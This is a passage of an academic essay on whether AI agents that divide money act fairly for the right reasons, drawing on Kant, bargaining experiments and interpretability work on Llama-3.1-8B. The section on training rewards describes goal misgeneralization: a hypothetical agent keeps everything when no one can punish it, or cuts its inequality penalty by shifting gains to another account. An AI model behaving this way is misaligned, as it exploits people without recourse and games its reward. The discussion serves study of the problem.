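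Neither ordinary bargaining nor removing punishment can settle what causes an agent's offers or whether its reasons are good ones.

### The argument against the anticipating agent

Kant's example suggests an argument that an anticipating agent only imitates fairness.

1. An agent treats someone fairly, in the fullest sense, only if it acts for a reason that makes the treatment fair.
2. An anticipating agent offers 40 dollars out of 100 because it expects that offer to earn it the most.
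3. Earning the agent the most is not what makes an offer of 40 dollars fair.
4. An anticipating agent therefore does not treat people fairly in the fullest sense.

The first premise does not require Kant's whole theory. The philosopher Julia Markovits argues in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010) that an action has moral worth when the reasons that motivate it are the same as the reasons that justify it. Someone who cares only about results can reject the premise, because the stranger gets 40 dollars either way. But even that person has a practical interest in the agent's reasons, because they help predict what it will do next.

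The second premise is true of the design by definition, although training may not produce the agent that the designer had in mind.

The third premise seems secure, because the same agent would offer 10 dollars if everyone accepted 10. A defender could reply that any offer is fair if the other person freely accepts it, but someone who badly needs money may accept 10 dollars and still have good grounds for complaint. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) uses a different standard, under which an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject the principles permitting it. An acceptance curve shows which offers people actually reject, which depends partly on how badly they need the money.

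Another reply is that predicting resentment requires an understanding of fairness. *Deterring Exploitation* (Drouvelis, Hanaki and Shimodaira, 2024) provides some support for this. In the experiment, 328 students in Osaka played in pairs, each starting with 1,000 yen. The proposer chose how much of the responder's money to take, and the responder could retaliate by destroying some of their own money before the proposer got it. In some versions the proposer could give money instead of taking it, and in some the responder could destroy the proposer's money at no cost. The table shows the average percentage that proposers took, with gifts counted as negative amounts.

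| | Proposer can only take | Proposer can take or give |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation costs the responder money | 54% | 61% |
| Retaliation can be free | 59% | 36% |

Proposers took much less only when they could have given money and the responder could retaliate for free. Drouvelis and colleagues estimated that proposers cared about the responder's payoff to a similar degree in all four versions. They conclude that the versions differed in how proposers expected responders to judge and punish them, since taking looks worse when giving was possible. If so, an agent designed to predict retaliation must account for how people judge an act in light of its alternatives.

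These proposers were not especially good at predicting retaliation, though. Those who could only take did not take less when retaliation was free than when it was costly, and they earned less on average (951 yen compared with 1,449). The difference between the lowest figure in the table and the figure for the basic game was also not statistically significant (p = 0.073).

An agent can sometimes predict how people will respond without a concept of fairness. Katz and Kraus's agent bargained well using only a record of which offers had succeeded. That record was enough because the game never changed. An agent that meets new games and new excuses would probably need some model of what people consider unfair.

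Such a model could be an internal state about fairness that causes the agent's offers. But a con artist also needs to understand trust, and we don't conclude from this that he is trustworthy. The anticipating agent uses its knowledge of fairness to estimate what an offer will cost it. When an offer's unfairness doesn't match the resentment it causes, as when a responder doesn't know how much money there is to divide, the agent responds to the resentment.

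### The argument against the inequity-averse agent

Kant also discusses people who help others because they enjoy making them happy. He calls such help right and amiable but denies that it has true moral worth, because it comes from inclination. The inequity-averse agent resembles these people more than it resembles the shopkeeper, because nobody has to threaten it to make it act fairly.

On Markovits's account, this agent's actions could have more moral worth than Kant would allow. If an even split is fair because it is equal, an agent motivated by the gap between two payoffs acts for the right reason. However, people do not judge fairness by that gap alone.

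Nicklisch and Wolff describe an earlier experiment, reported in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003), in which responders were offered 2 while the proposer kept 8. They rejected this split about five times as often when the proposer could have chosen 5 each as when the only alternative gave the responder nothing.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula does not include the alternative. With an envy weight of 0.5, accepting the split is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so the responder rejects it regardless of the alternative. With a weight of 0.25, accepting is worth 0.5, so the responder always accepts. No fixed weight makes a responder reject the split in one game and accept it in the other.

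Later experiments found a similar pattern, though overall rejection rates differed. Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, tested 50 students in Australia. Hinz, Nicklisch and Sommer (2024), in *Reciprocity models revisited*, tested 427 responders in Germany using slightly different alternatives.

| Proposer's alternative to the 8–2 split | Rejections in Güney and Newell | Rejections in Hinz and colleagues |
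|---|---|---|
| An equal split | 60% | 57% |
| A split favouring the responder (2–8 or 3–7) | 42% | 48% |
| No real alternative | 14% | 35% |
| A worse split for the responder (10–0 or 9–1) | 18% | 32% |

A proposer who does not choose a 2–8 split has a partial excuse, because that split would have been unfair to the proposer. Responders seem to have made some allowance for this.

The outcome still matters on its own, since between 14 and 35 per cent of responders rejected the split even when the proposer had no choice. Hinz and colleagues paid only about one responder in ten, which lowered the expected cost of rejecting and may help to explain the higher figure. In a second experiment, Güney and Newell removed the proposer's control over the offer, so that responders could not read an intention into it. The difference in rejection rates between the game with an equal alternative and the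 game with a worse one then fell from 42 percentage points to 22. They conclude that intentions and outcomes both matter, and that intentions matter more. In the working-paper version of their study, Falk and colleagues report that their data fit models that include both, but not models that include only one.

If a supplier delivers only half an order, an agent that ignores intentions responds the same way whether a flood caused the shortfall or the supplier sold the other half to a higher bidder. This is mainly a problem when the agent responds to other people's choices, because when it divides money itself, it already knows its alternatives.

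### Building intentions into the formula

A designer can make the agent's utility depend on other people's intentions, and economists have proposed several ways to do this. In one model that Hinz and colleagues tested, the unkindness of an offer is the gap between the two payoffs multiplied by an intention factor. The factor is 1 if the proposer could have treated the responder better without ending up with less than the responder. It is lower if the better alternative would have left the proposer with less, and it falls to a minimum that varies from person to person if there was no better alternative.

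For the 8–2 split, accepting is worth 2 to the responder. Rejecting is worth

ψ × θ × 6 × 8

where ψ is how much the responder cares about reciprocity, θ is the intention factor, 6 is the gap and 8 is what the proposer loses. Suppose that ψ is 0.1 and the responder's minimum for θ is 0.25. If the proposer passed over an equal split, rejecting is worth 4.8, so the responder rejects. If the alternative was 3–7, θ is one third and rejecting is worth 1.6. If the alternative was worse for the responder, rejecting is worth 1.2. In both of those cases the responder accepts.

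This model described behaviour fairly well when the proposer had two options, but did worse with four. Whenever an equal split is available, it sets θ to 1 and predicts the same rate of rejection for a given offer, whatever the other options are. But 50 per cent of responders rejected the 8–2 split when the other options were 5–5, 9–1 and 10–0, and 62 per cent rejected it when the others were 5–5, 6–4 and 7–3. Responders seem to have judged the offer against the whole set of options.

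The main rival model compares an offer with the midpoint between the best and worst payoffs the responder could have received. It predicts that nobody would reject 8–2 when the only alternative is 9–1, but 32 per cent did. Taken literally, it also allows proposers to make offers in order to have them rejected, which Hinz and colleagues exclude as implausible. Nicklisch and Wolff cite the economist Joel Sobel's criticism that such models fit experimental results because they are flexible. A fit of that kind is weaker support for a model than a correct prediction.

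A designer can make an agent respond to intentions, but the available formulas do not reproduce human judgements even in games with four options. A critic can also point to considerations the formulas leave out, such as promises, effort or need. At some point the disagreement becomes one about what it means to act for the right reasons. One side thinks it consists of responding to the right considerations across enough cases. The other thinks the agent must also recognise those considerations as reasons, which no term added to the formula would guarantee.

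### The reward and the goal an agent learns

Both arguments take the agent's motive as given, which is reasonable if a designer writes the utility function directly into the program. But in reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward, and training produces a policy that may pursue something else.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed how this happens in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end. It had learned to go to the end of the level, which earned the same reward in training as going to the coin.

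An inequality penalty can fail in the same way. Suppose a designer trains an agent with a guilt weight of 0.6 to divide cash, which is always worth the same to both sides. A policy that equalises the two sides' gains and a policy that always hands over half the units both earn the maximum reward. If the agent later divides goods worth only 70 per cent as much to the recipient as to the agent, the first policy gives away 59 per cent of them and the second still gives half.

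Training on a wider range of cases helps only if the reward for handling them correctly is large enough to affect the policy. Suppose that one training game in 1,000 is a dictator game and the rest are ultimatum games. The agent could learn to offer half only when someone can reject its offer. It would then keep everything in the dictator games, which gives an agent with this guilt weight a reward of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for sharing equally. That 0.1 loss averages only 0.0001 per game across all training games. Training may never correct such a small loss, and the agent would then behave like an anticipating agent despite the fairness term in its reward.

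*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can earn close to the best possible average reward and still pursue the wrong goal, because the situations that would reveal the error are rare. Regret is the difference between what a policy earns in a situation and the most it could have earned. If training minimises the largest regret instead of maximising average reward, a rare situation counts as much as a common one. In simple grid worlds, regret-based training methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, although they didn't always find the intended policy.

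This approach would make the agent's failure in the dictator game easy to see, but it relies on the reward being correct. If the reward counts only the money in one account, an agent can reduce its inequality penalty by moving its gains to another account. Its regret is then zero, even though its partner is no better off.

An agent trained only to earn money, among people who reject any offer below half, might learn to prefer equal splits because they were always profitable. It would then share even where nobody could punish it. Something similar may have happened to the villagers on Yasawa Island, if growing up under social sanctions gave them a lasting preference for sharing. An agent's training reward is therefore useful evidence about its motive, but not proof.

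### Changing a language model's gifts from the inside

Researchers can look for an agent's motive in its internal activity. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, the small language model that gave away 46.4 per cent in the dictator game. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity down into a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many of these correspond to something a person can recognise.

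The researchers gave the model two prompts that differed in one word. The model gave 49.1 per cent on average when told it was a generous decision maker and 22.1 per cent when told it was selfish. The researchers then looked for features that differed consistently between the two prompts across eight variations in wording and amount, and selected 2,048, about 0.024 per cent of the total.

Some of these features promoted words such as "split" and "equal", and others promoted "zero" and "minimal". Among the features that seemed to concern strategy, about a third related to fairness and two thirds to self-interest. Most of the fairness features were more active during multi-step reasoning tasks, such as mathematics problems, than during tasks that call for quick associations.

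To test whether the features affected the model's choices, Zhang and colleagues kept the generous prompt but replaced the activity of selected features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing the 328 features associated with reasoning reduced the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, a little over a third of the difference between the two prompts. Replacing a similar number associated with quick judgements reduced it by 1.0 point, and replacing the same number of unclassified features reduced it by 0.6.

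They also combined the differences into a steering vector, a single adjustment they could add to the model's activity under a neutral prompt. The vector worked in games other than the one they had used to construct it. As the first player in a trust game, the model normally invested 16.4 per cent of its money. Steering raised this to 43.2 per cent in the generous direction and lowered it to 2.8 per cent in the selfish direction. Contributions to public goods and offers in the ultimatum game also moved in the expected directions.

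The results are good evidence that some internal features can cause generous choices and that the model uses some of them in more than one game. It is less clear that these features represent fairness. The researchers found them by telling the model to be generous or selfish, so they may represent that instruction or a general tendency to send money to the other player. Investing more in the trust game could also reflect trust or a taste for risk rather than fairness.

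Some evidence points to a broader concern with equal treatment. Steering the model in the generous direction also raised the lowest offer it would accept as a responder, whereas simple generosity should have lowered it. Yamagishi and colleagues found that people's readiness to reject unfair offers was not associated with generosity, so the model's behaviour may be organised differently from ours.

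Changing the value of a gift is one way to separate generosity from fairness. If each unit is worth four times as much to the recipient, a gift of 20 per cent makes the payoffs equal. Features that represent equality should then move the model's gift towards 20 per cent, even if that means giving less, while features that represent generosity should increase the gift. Zhang and colleagues report that, with this multiplier, steering in the generous direction increased gifts. This fits generosity better than equality, unless the model had been giving less than 20 per cent.

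The vector could also have shifted the model's numerical answers in general. Steering hardly changed its answers to three arithmetic puzzles, which is evidence against that explanation. But those answers may have been harder to shift because the puzzles, unlike gifts, have correct answers.

The experiments also don't establish why the model gives 46 per cent when nobody tells it to be generous. They show that changing these features is enough to change its choices, but other features might produce its usual gifts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have captured only part of the process and that their labels for the features are descriptive.

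### Learning another person's standards

An agent's behavior in new cases should show whether it has a preference or only a collection of learned responses. A separate team, Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025), tested this in people in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning of others' preferences*, published in *eLife*.

The study tested whether people could learn to reject offers that were unfair in their own favour. Adults seldom reject these, and children start to dislike getting more than others at about eight, some four years after they start to dislike getting less. In the first experiment, 200 people accepted or rejected splits of a dollar for themselves, then did the same on behalf of someone else, the "Teacher". After each decision for the Teacher, they saw what the Teacher would have preferred. One group's Teacher rejected all unequal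 splits, and the other group's Teacher rejected only those in which the Teacher got less. Finally, the participants made decisions for themselves again.

People whose Teacher disliked being ahead became more willing to turn down offers in their own favour. Their rejection rate rose by about 10 percentage points more than the other group's for offers of 70 cents and 15 points more for offers of 90 cents. They also came to rate those offers as less fair.

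Participants could have learned a separate habit for each offer, such as "reject 90 cents". To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment that showed participants the Teacher's preferences about moderately unequal splits but not about the most extreme ones. The participants still became more likely to reject offers of 90 cents, by about 12 points relative to the other group. In both experiments, a model that estimated the Teacher's envy and guilt weights best fitted the decisions participants made for the Teacher. It did better than models that learned the value of accepting or rejecting each offer separately, including one that applied what it learned to similar offers.

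The second Teacher accepted offers in the Teacher's own favour, so some of the difference between the groups may come from people in that group learning to accept such offers. The researchers recommend adding a group with no feedback or an indifferent Teacher. *eLife*'s assessment describes the evidence as incomplete. People also made their final decisions straight after the lessons, so the experiment can't show whether the new standards last.

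The same procedure could distinguish three kinds of artificial agent. An agent that has learned only habits will decide poorly for the Teacher when it meets a new split. An anticipating agent, such as Gal and colleagues' agent, can infer the Teacher's envy and guilt weights and decide well for the Teacher, but will still accept 90 cents for itself. Only an agent that gives up its own 90 cents has adopted the Teacher's preference as well as learned to predict it.

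Testers should be careful with that last result too, because neural networks often extend a pattern from one number to a nearby one. An agent that learned to reject 70 cents might reject 90 without any preference about inequality. Better evidence would come from testing whether the agent now shares when it plays the dictator in a dictator game, or whether it turns down a larger portion of goods as well as cash.

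### Whether norms are more than sanctions

If human fairness mostly consists of following norms that other people enforce, looking for a motive behind fair behaviour could be a mistake. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) develop a view of this kind in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They hold that behaviour is normative in a community when its members conventionally encourage it or discourage the alternatives. What counts as appropriate varies between communities and situations, so there is no single standard for an agent to learn.

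On this view, Kant's shopkeeper genuinely follows the norm of honest pricing. He responds to the pattern of approval and disapproval that makes it a norm, and following a norm may involve little else. The view is also practical, because a developer does not have to choose one theory of fairness for everybody.

Leibo and colleagues' account doesn't fully support the anticipating agent, because they don't think people usually calculate the expected sanction before they act. They suggest that people ask, in effect, what someone like them does in a situation like this, and continue the pattern. A person who has always shared may therefore go on sharing in an anonymous game, where an anticipating agent would stop. A language model, which learns to continue patterns in human writing, fits this description better than either design does.

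The most serious objection is that communities also enforce unfair norms. Suppose the shopkeeper's other customers threaten to leave if he serves a family from an unpopular minority. If his honesty depends entirely on sanctions, he will turn the family away. He then follows the local norm as reliably as when he charged the child the right price. Someone who charged fair prices because customers deserve them would serve the family and accept the loss.

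A defender could say that this second shopkeeper is following another norm, perhaps one he learned in a different community. That may well explain how he came to hold his view, but it doesn't show which of the two norms is fair, and a theory of what people find appropriate isn't designed to show that.

### Testing for the right reasons

Recent work on language models looks for ways to test whether a model's answers rest on moral reasons. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues distinguish moral performance, producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning it has seen but does not understand.

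Familiar test questions make this problem worse. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with professional philosophers and members of the public. The models generally did better than the public on standard ethical vignettes, which make the morally important facts obvious. Several models did significantly worse on new scenarios that hid those facts among irrelevant details.

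A tester could apply the same idea to an agent that divides money, using one set of dictator games in which the agent earned all the money and another in which the recipient did. An anticipating agent keeps everything in both sets if it believes that nobody can punish it. An agent that uses Fehr and Schmidt's formula with a guilt weight above one half shares equally in both. An agent that responds to effort gives the recipient more when the recipient earned the money.

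The tester should also change details that are irrelevant to fairness, such as the name of the currency, which affected Gemini 2.0 Flash's gifts. An agent with a fixed formula would ignore the name, but it would also ignore who earned the money. If an agent ignored the name but considered who earned the money, in unfamiliar games and without any threat of punishment, that would be much stronger evidence that it acts for the reasons that make a division fair.
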